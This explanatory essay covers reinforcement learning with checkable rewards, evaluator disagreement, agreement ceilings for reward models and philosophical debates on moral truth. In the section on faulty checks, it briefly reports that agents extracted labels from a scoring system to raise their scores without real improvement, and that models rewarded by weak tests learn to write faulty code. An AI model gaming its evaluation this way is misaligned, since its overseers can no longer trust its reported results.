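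AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

Developers now apply a similar idea to language models, chiefly in mathematics and programming. They call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the newer method that Lambert lists alongside RLHF. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks whether the final answer matches a known one or whether the code passes its tests. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. People still choose the problems and supply the answers or tests, but they don't have to show the model how to solve them.

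A common version compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then pushes the model towards each success with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

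In an influential demonstration in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way, without first showing it human-written solutions. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American high-school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

### Does this training add ability?

Some researchers doubt that such training teaches a language model anything new. A model can only repeat a success it has already had, so training may only make it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. To test this, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

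Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts before training. After training, it solves the first on 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

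A lucky guess counts as a solution in this test. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. To rule this out, Yue and colleagues examined some of the written reasoning and also tested programming, where guessing is much harder. A stronger objection is that the training may have been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model couldn't solve in any number of attempts.

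The mathematics results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues fit the view that training often draws out ability a model already has. Their four-billion-parameter student solved 10.9% of test problems before training and 22.9% after reinforcement learning with correct answers. It still reached 19.6% when the answers came from a supervisor that could solve only 4.3% of the test problems. With the most trustworthy of those answers it reached 22.0%, although only about 69% of them were right. If the student had needed the answers to learn new mathematics, so many wrong ones should have lowered its score more.

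AlphaGo Zero shows that learning from results can build skill from nothing, since it started with no human knowledge for training to bring out. But in self-play one side wins every game, so even a beginner gets useful feedback, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. A fixed set of mathematics problems lacks these advantages. A language model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight attempts, so it rarely learns anything from that problem. Whether training adds ability therefore depends partly on whether developers can supply problems just beyond what the model can already do.

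The dispute matters more for predicting how far the method can go than for comparing a machine with its trainers. A user usually sees one answer, so a model whose success rate on a kind of problem rises from 5% to 90% has become far more accurate on it, even if the right solution was always among its possible outputs.

### When the check is wrong

An automatic check can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix faults in real software. People had already screened this version of the benchmark to remove bad problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems with many failures, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's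 500.

The audit concerned tests for measuring models, but developers also use tests of this kind to reward models during training. A model learns to avoid correct programs if the test rejects them, and to write more faulty ones if the test accepts them, as happened when Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests. A faulty test gives the same wrong verdict every time, like a mistake that all evaluators share, so running it more often doesn't help. The agents that extracted labels from Anthropic's scoring system exploited a different weakness. Their scores were accurate, but the agents could raise them without finding a better way to train the student.

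Checks also cover only what someone thought to specify. Proof-checking software can confirm every step of a formal proof with very little risk of error, but a person has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A program can pass all of its tests and still be insecure, hard to maintain or useful for a purpose its owner would reject. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code that no human can reliably judge to be safe.

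Many other questions have no check available during training. The result may come too late, as with a forecast of how a pension reform will work in 30 years. It may also be impossible to observe. When a patient recovers, for example, nobody can know whether another treatment would have worked better. The quality of a legal argument, an apology or a research plan is a matter of judgment, so a developer training a model to produce one must go back to evaluators or to another model that imitates them. Some moral and personal questions may not even have an agreed answer to check against.

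## How much do human evaluators disagree, and what ceiling does that set?

When no program can check an answer, developers usually have to rely on evaluators' judgments, and evaluators often disagree. When they do, a system that gives one answer to each question cannot match all of them. The more evenly they split, the less often it can match them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose evaluators S and T label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, with these invented results:

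| | T: safe | T: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: safe | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| S: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. But S calls 90% of the answers safe and T calls 85% safe. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

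$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.85-0.78}{1-0.78} = 0.32$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. It is low here because S and T agree on only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. If they had been choosing the better of two answers, and each had picked the left-hand one half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

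Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of evaluators, even if some skipped some cases. It compares the disagreement within cases with the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled across cases. On a rating scale, it can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5.

### Agreement in preference data

Ouyang and colleagues, whose project produced the standard RLHF recipe, reported that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a 2022 paper on training an early assistant, Anthropic's researchers reported that they agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

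Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two public collections in which several evaluators judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging if evaluators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives more weight to larger differences, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Evaluators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's.

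More recent figures depend heavily on the task and on how researchers handle disputed cases. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.70 among a small group of PhD students, but it also removed the 15% of samples on which the students could not agree. The original release of HelpSteer2 likewise left out pairs with high disagreement. Agreement calculated after removing disputed cases will be too high, and users will still ask the kinds of question that researchers removed.

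*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement at the low end of the range. Panels of five professional designers compared graphics from four image generators, and alpha for their rankings was about 0.19. The designers agreed about as much as people do about sushi and films, and much less than people do about the quality of photographic images.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

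*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained experts agree more than crowdworkers. The researchers wrote prompts in which people describe symptoms of mental illness, and four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered 90 each. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and comparing practice ratings. They then rated all 360 answers for eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm, on five-point scales.

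The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Alpha ranged from −0.203 to 0.209, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for drawing conclusions. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the intraclass correlation, but not above 0.556 for any quality.

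The lowest values were for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that psychiatrist A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. In interviews, C explained that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their standards consistently, so more ratings from either would not have narrowed the gap.

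Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. The ratings fit a simpler explanation, that C was stricter about nearly everything. If C had rated every answer one point below A, alpha would be lower, but the two would still rank the answers identically and pick the same one in every comparison. The coefficients therefore don't measure how often these psychiatrists would disagree in RLHF comparisons, where raters only choose the better answer.

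The psychiatrists disagreed more on some dangerous topics. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on answers about attention-deficit disorder. That difference is statistically significant but small. The ratings of three psychiatrists show that experts can hold incompatible standards, but not how common each standard is in the profession.

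### Why evaluators disagree

Disagreement has several causes, and each leaves different traces in the data.

| Cause | Example | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An evaluator clicks the wrong button | The same person answers differently next time |
| Unclear instructions | One evaluator penalises omissions and another only errors | Agreement rises when the instructions improve |
| Ambiguous case | A question about Malaysia's independence can refer to 1957 (Malaya) or 1963 (the formation of Malaysia) | Evaluators accept each other's answers |
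| Missing knowledge | An evaluator overlooks a mathematical error | The verdict changes once someone explains the error |
| Taste | One evaluator likes long answers and another short ones | Each person's choices follow a pattern across many cases |
| Differing values | Evaluators disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse | People see the same facts and give different reasons |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. For example, one answer to a number theory question wrongly recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. Disputes about refusals were common in MultiPref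 and rare in HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes without asking the evaluators, and they agreed with each other about them only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

Unclear instructions are the easiest cause of disagreement to test, because researchers can rewrite them. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three people judged whether each answer was correct. When the researchers told them to look for omissions as well as errors and to focus on major ones, unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75%. More than a third of the split verdicts disappeared without any change in the evaluators' values.

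Asking people for their reasons can separate mistakes from defensible differences. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained each label. They later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. If someone no longer accepted their own explanation, the label was probably an error. The study found many such errors among the legitimate differences, so researchers who treat all disagreement as meaningful will keep the mistakes too.

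In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal while highlighting the words that justified the label. When two people split between "hateful" and "offensive", their highlighted words overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases. The average overlap was about as large as between people who chose the same label. This suggests that they noticed the same words but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places. However, with only three labels per post, nobody can tell whether a particular dissenter was careless.

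Some apparent disagreement arises because evaluators have to pick a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by most of the three people who judged them. The researchers see this as evidence that several culturally grounded answers can be valid together. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same criterion. The 79% therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but the argument about culture has to rest on the reasons they wrote down.

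Another approach is to record who gave each judgment. The DICES dataset (Aroyo et al., 2023) collects many safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations from people of different backgrounds. Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in it. Accidental clicks should not depend on a rater's background, so this pattern suggests lasting differences between people, though these may be in knowledge or interpretation as well as values. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) also links ratings to its 1,500 individual participants, who come from 75 countries, so researchers can check whether each person rates consistently.

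### People who disagree with themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in factors such as how much longer they could expect to live with the transplant, how many dependents they had and how long they had been on the waiting list. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared in every session with the layout changed. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

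When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, individuals made the same choice at least 99% of the time. On controversial cases, they departed from their own usual choice more often. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10–18%, but the rates for the individual cases that met its definition of controversial range from about 10% to 14%. In the larger study, only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated case the same way each time.

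In the larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1 in one case), so haste does not seem to explain those departures. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of a patient, and found that people were least consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal.

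These results let us compare how often people disagree with themselves and with each other. In one case, 53% of all choices favoured one patient and 47% the other, so two people would agree about half the time. The stability figures imply that one person answering twice would give the same answer about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement in this case therefore came from lasting differences between people. The eye doctors who graded photographs twice also agreed with themselves more than with each other, but by a smaller margin.

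People can be less consistent when they judge chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored information about them. Ten of these people judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first found one answer much better and 59% when they had found it slightly better. Not every change was a reversal, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

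Evaluators' judgments can also shift in the same direction. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of psychology experiments, finds that the order of questions probably affects judgments of difficult dilemmas, but that the evidence for an influence of disgust on moral judgment is weak. It also describes a study in which people responded differently to the same dilemma depending on whether it was worded in terms of people dying or being saved. If every evaluator sees the same wording in the same order, these effects may add to the errors they share.

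### Are some answers not preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether evaluators have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's earlier and later answers to the same political question were only weakly related.

In their most striking example, from PRISM, one person rated the same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, a chatbot responded to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help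 overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the 25 that showed no real preference don't imply that most ratings reflect none. More broadly, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. Someone who gives erratic scores out of 100 may still have a preference. PRISM's participants often rated several chatbots' answers side by side, so a greeting might get a low score next to a better one and a high score next to a worse one. The same person might still choose consistently between two particular greetings.

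Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They infer that inconsistency biases the result towards leniency. But people who rate almost everything near 100 will look consistent however little thought they give it, so removing inconsistent raters could introduce its own bias. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether removing them produces better reward models. Their findings best support repeating some questions in every dataset, which takes little extra work and shows how much of the disagreement could come from raters changing their own answers.

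### The agreement ceiling

Whatever the causes, disagreement limits how often any fixed answer can match the evaluators. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefers answer A and the rest prefer B. A machine that always chooses A matches a randomly selected evaluator with probability $p$, and one that always chooses B does so with probability $1-p$. A machine that sometimes chooses A and sometimes B falls between the two. The best possible rate is therefore

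$$\max(p,\,1-p)$$

The average of this over all cases is the agreement ceiling. Two randomly selected evaluators agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which has probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

| How evaluators split | Two evaluators agree | Ceiling for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% |
| Half of the cases 90/10, half 60/40 | 67% | 75% |

In the last row, evaluators match each other only 67% of the time, but a machine can match an evaluator 75% of the time because it can always give the majority's answer, while each evaluator is sometimes in the minority. Even a more capable machine could not exceed 75%.

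Average agreement alone does not determine the ceiling. Evaluators would also agree 67% of the time if every case split about 79/21, which would put the ceiling at 79%. If they were unanimous on 34% of cases and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be only 67%. In general, if average agreement between two options is $a$, the ceiling lies between $a$ and

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported, that means somewhere between 73% and 84%.

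*TripScore* (2025), a test of AI travel planning, makes the stronger assumption that each case has one hidden correct verdict and that people disagree only because they miss it at random, with the same probability in every case. With three possible verdicts and 71.7% agreement between people, it calculates that a typical person gives the correct verdict 83.9% of the time. If people disagree because they want different holidays, there is no hidden correct verdict and the 83.9% figure is meaningless.

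Small panels make the ceiling look higher than it is. Zhu and colleagues put theirs at 74.1%, based on the average share of the five designers who took the more popular side. But when five people choose between two sides, at least three always agree. If the designers had tossed coins, the average majority share would have been 69%, even though the true ceiling for predicting a coin toss is 50%. The designers agreed more than they would have by chance, but 74.1% makes their agreement look stronger than it was.

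*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by dividing the evaluators of each case into two groups. It estimates the best answer from one group and tests it on the other, so chance patterns in the test votes cannot inflate the result. With few evaluators per group, this can make the ceiling look too low, because a small group's majority may differ from the majority of all evaluators. The paper interprets a score above the estimated ceiling as a sign of an error, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

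The ceiling also assumes that the machine doesn't know whose judgment it has to match. In the kidney case that split 53/47, a machine that always gave the more common answer would match 53% of answers, but one that predicted each person's usual choice would match about 86%.

### What accuracy scores for reward models mean

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it gives the higher score to the answer an evaluator preferred. In the example with a ceiling of 75%, a reward model that agrees with evaluators 75% of the time can't improve on this measure, even though it seems to be wrong a quarter of the time. A model that agrees 70% of the time is only five percentage points below the limit.

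Developers can also raise the score without changing the model. If they remove the 60/40 cases from the example, the ceiling rises to 90%. If they keep those cases but use the majority's choice as the answer key, a perfect score is possible. Scores from datasets that handle disputes differently are therefore not comparable. Muhumuza and colleagues found that a standard classifier matched the majority label on 69% of posts overall, but on 80% of the posts on which people had agreed and 58% of those on which they had not.

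*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports an accuracy of 72.8% on strong preferences, and people repeated 74% of their strong preferences three days later. The formula for two evaluators also applies to one person on two occasions. If someone repeats 74% of their choices, a model could match up to 85% of them, so the model may have considerable room for improvement even though its accuracy is close to 74%.

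A machine can match people better than they match each other without having better judgment. In *TaP*, the highest agreement between a person and a language model was 90%, compared with nearly 80% between people. The paper concludes that the models' verdicts reliably reflect human preferences. That may be true, but any judge that usually gives the most popular answer will agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

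Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a reward model is. On a pair of answers that splits evaluators 60/40, a model that gives the popular answer a 99% chance of being preferred scores as well as one that gives it 60%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models tend to be overconfident on such pairs. In one model they trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the two answers' scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when evaluators agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed. RLHF then rewards a chatbot for satisfying one side of a dispute almost as much as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

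The ceiling limits a machine's agreement with evaluators, not its accuracy. Suppose the cases in the example have correct answers, and the majority is right on the 90/10 cases but wrong on the 60/40 ones. A machine that was always correct would agree with evaluators 90% of the time on the 90/10 cases and 40% on the 60/40 cases, averaging 65%. A machine that always gave the majority's answer, including its mistakes, would average 75%. If all evaluators made the same mistake on every case, the ceiling would be 100%, but a machine would have to be wrong every time to reach it.

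## Is there a right answer to learn when people disagree?

A machine that disagrees with most of its evaluators may be making a mistake or correcting one, depending on what its developers want it to learn. That could be what evaluators say, what is true, or what evaluators would say if they were better placed to judge, for instance with more information and time.

Two disputed questions show how these targets differ. How many people lived in the Americas just before Columbus arrived in 1492? And if only one kidney is available for two equally ill patients, should a parent of young children get it ahead of someone without children?

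| Target | Population in 1492 | Kidney for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators say | The spread of historians' estimates | The share of people who favour the parent |
| What is true | One number | Philosophers dispute whether any answer is true independently of people's attitudes |
| What evaluators would say if better placed | The estimate they would give with more evidence and time | The choice they would make if informed, rested and unbiased |

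If the target is what evaluators say, a machine can match the group's answers better than any one evaluator does, but it can't correct them. If the target is the truth, a machine could come closer to the population figure than every historian, but for the kidney question the comparison makes sense only if there is a moral truth. With the third target, a machine can improve on all its present evaluators on both questions, if there is a fact about what they would say.

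Even what evaluators say depends on how researchers ask. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant read one of four versions. Of those asked about a repairman, 71.1% said it was permissible for him to divert the train, and the share was the same for a robot. It was 61.8% when the text added that company engineers had programmed the robot, and 62.9% when the question was whether the engineers could permissibly program it to divert the train. These gaps are modest and only just statistically significant, if at all. Still, a developer who wants a robot to act in ways people approve of would have to decide which of these questions to ask them.

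### An answer that nobody can check

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated in 1939 that about 8.4 million people lived in the Americas before Columbus. In 1966, Henry Dobyns put the figure at 90 to 112 million. Nobody took a census of the two continents, and epidemics killed much of the population before anyone could have. But a definite number of people were alive there on any given day in 1492, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

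Training on evaluators' judgments can't reward a machine for finding that number if most evaluators believe a different one. A developer could look for indirect evidence by testing the machine on towns whose surviving censuses had been hidden from it. If the machine's errors averaged 15% and historians' errors averaged 40%, that would be a reason to trust it more about 1492. However, colonial officials mostly counted towns after epidemics had reached them. A machine could do well on those towns and still misjudge how many people had died before anyone counted.

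Historians with every surviving document and unlimited time might still not be able to determine the population, because much of the evidence has rotted away. They might justifiably agree on a range, but the actual population was a single number that could fall inside or outside it. So even on a plain matter of fact, the truth can differ from what better-placed evaluators would conclude, and a machine trained to match one has a different target from a machine trained to match the other.

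### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The kidney question might be like the population question, with a true answer that some people miss. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought not. In *Ethics* (1977), he argued that there are no objective values, meaning roughly that nothing is right or wrong independently of human attitudes and practices. One of his arguments starts from disagreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* presents it as a search for the best explanation:

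1. Moral views vary enormously, and moral disputes are unusually hard to settle.
2. Perhaps objective values exist, and some cultures perceive them less clearly than others.
3. Or perhaps moral views reflect the ways of life that people take part in. Mackie's example, which a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes, is that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
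4. Ways of life explain the variation better, so it gives us reason to doubt that objective values exist.

Disagreement alone does not show that there is no right answer. Historians disagree about how many people lived in the Americas in 1492, but nobody concludes that there was no true number. According to course notes from Pomona College, Mackie thought moral disagreements were different because, unlike disagreements on other subjects, they do not come from inadequate evidence.

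Moral realists, who believe some moral claims are objectively true, reply that many moral disputes come from inadequate evidence. One person may favour the parent because she expects the children to end up in foster care, while another expects relatives to take them in. If they agreed about the children's prospects, they might agree about the kidney. Self-interest also distorts judgment. A slaveholder's belief that slavery is acceptable is poor evidence against a moral truth, just as a tobacco company's doubts that smoking causes cancer are poor evidence that it doesn't. Realists can add that philosophers have argued for centuries about whether objective values exist. If lasting disagreement showed that a question had no true answer, Mackie's own thesis could not be true.

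Anti-realists answer that some disagreement would remain after all this. Two people could agree on every fact about the patients and the children, and one could still insist that each patient has an equal claim while the other gave weight to the children's loss. No further observation would show that either was wrong. Mackie also doubted that people mostly apply shared principles to different facts. He thought they often react directly to particular acts, so people who agreed on the facts and principles could still disagree about cases.

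The argument's strength depends on how much informed and unbiased people would still disagree, which nobody has measured. It is weak for slavery, where self-interest explains much of the historical disagreement, and stronger for the kidney case, where most people who answer have nothing to gain. Even if disagreement remained after every correction, realism could still be true, because some moral truths might be impossible to discover, as the population of 1492 may be. But a developer who believed in undiscoverable moral truths would still have no way to tell which answers to train on.

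### What averaging moral judgments can achieve

For a moral realist, averaging moral judgments works under the same conditions as averaging any other judgments, and it fails when people share a prejudice, just as it fails when they share any other mistake. In a society that has brought nearly everyone up to accept slavery, adding more votes makes the majority more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

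On Mackie's view, there is no objective moral answer for the average to approach. Philosophers usually read him as holding that ordinary moral claims are all false because they presuppose objective values, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes that reading. Averaging would still cancel people's momentary departures from their own usual choices, giving a steadier picture of what they favour. That picture may be a fair basis for a hospital's policy because it gives everyone's opinion some weight, but the hospital could not justify using it on grounds of accuracy.

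Condorcet's jury theorem applies only if the right answer does not depend on the votes. Suppose instead that "right" meant whatever most people favour, and that 60% of a population favour the parent. A random sample of 101 people would then contain a majority for the parent about 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for judges who are each right 60% of the time. But that 98% measures only how reliably the sample reflects majority opinion. If support fell to 40% next year, samples would favour the opposite answer just as reliably. Condorcet's judges can all be wrong at once, but a population's majority view cannot be wrong if it is right by definition, so the vote is evidence only of what the population favours.

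### Would better-placed people agree?

Some philosophers have proposed a stricter standard than present opinion, based on what people would think under better conditions. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is consistent. The observer has no personal stake and no feelings towards particular individuals, but is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because including it would make the definition circular.

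The definition requires that "any" ideal observer would approve, so if some would approve of favouring the parent and others would disapprove, favouring the parent would be neither right nor wrong by this standard. Richard Brandt objected in the 1950s that ideal observers could react differently. Firth took his list from the ways people already criticise moral judgments, for example as ignorant or partial, but it is still open to dispute. Someone who thinks love for a particular person can reveal what is at stake would not accept a judge who has no such feelings.

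In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls proposed collecting the judgments of real people who are competent judges, meaning that they are reasonably intelligent and informed, open to argument and aware of their own prejudices. He wanted only judgments that they felt sure of and had made calmly, with nothing to gain. A philosopher would then look for principles that yield the same verdicts. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls said that when a principle conflicts with a firm judgment, a person could revise either one, until they fit together in what he called reflective equilibrium. Someone who favours the parent but also believes that all patients have equal claims would have to give up one of these views or find a principle that reconciles them.

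People who start from different judgments could each revise them into a consistent set of views and still disagree. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same views. Each person revises their own judgments, so no outsider dictates the result, but somebody has to decide who counts as a competent judge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea to all of humanity. A powerful AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes agree, and it would take less to block an action than to authorise one. The predicted wishes therefore need not converge on everything. If they stayed divided about kidneys, the AI would have no instruction to follow.

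Yudkowsky wanted to keep the programmers' own moral views from deciding the outcome, but the programmers would still have to define the extrapolation. How they defined the condition about growing up together could matter a lot, because people who spend time together come to agree partly by learning from each other and partly by conforming. A procedure that simulated more contact might produce more agreement even if nobody had learned anything, and the order in which the simulated people met each argument might determine what they agreed on. Agreement among idealized people can support a moral answer only if that answer wasn't built into the way they were idealized.

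### Correcting a surgeon's judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a more modest idealization, in which an AI predicts what a transplant surgeon would choose without ignorance, confusion or bias. One surgeon told them about a 3 a.m. call after a car crash had killed a kidney donor. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others.

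Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a precedent from Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They report that a 1976 study confirmed his claim. Their own method has three main stages.

1. Researchers ask the public and medical staff what should and should not influence who gets a kidney. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success. The vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. People were divided over criminal records and the number of dependents.
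2. Participants choose between patients whose features pull in different directions, or flip a coin if they see no significant difference. A machine-learning model then learns to predict each person's choices.
3. Researchers estimate how the choices would change without the distortions. To reduce bias, they hide the features that participants themselves consider irrelevant, and look for stand-ins such as postal codes, which can reveal race. To measure ignorance, they give participants different amounts of information. To detect confusion, they compare choices between patients described by three, six or nine features.

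The method has the advantage of holding people to their own standards, since most people admit that moral judgments should not rest on ignorance or prejudice. It also defines "more reliable than the trainer" without requiring moral truth. The AI is more reliable than the surgeon at 3 a.m. if it comes closer to what the same surgeon would choose when rested and informed, and researchers could partly test this by asking him again under those conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat such corrected judgments as evidence of right and wrong, not as what makes an act right or wrong. If the AI disagreed with the surgeon, he would have a reason to think again, but he would still make the decision.

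Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they have not tested every step, and some steps look difficult. Suppose 60% of participants favour a patient who never drank over a former heavy drinker, but only 45% do in a comparable group that has read about the causes of addiction. At least 15% of people would then change their minds after the reading, but we can't tell from the figures whether our surgeon is one of them. Someone also has to choose the reading, and an article about relapse after transplants might move opinion the other way. If a feature matters more to people when they see nine features instead of three, they may be confused or sensibly taking the context into account. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these are hard to tell apart.

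The method also does not guarantee agreement about the parent. It might settle disputes that rest on false beliefs about what would happen to the children, but informed people could still disagree about how much the children should count.

### Delphi, a model of crowd morality

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that returns a short moral verdict on any situation a user describes. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdworker judgments from existing datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi labeled "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

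On new examples from the same collection, Delphi's verdicts were correct 92.8% of the time by crowdworkers' standards, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report 79.5% for GPT-4, which had not trained on the collection. Delphi's figure measures how well it predicts the judgments of a particular group of people, most of them white, educated Americans. The figure is also weak evidence about disputed questions, because many of the examples are easy and one of the source datasets deliberately left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

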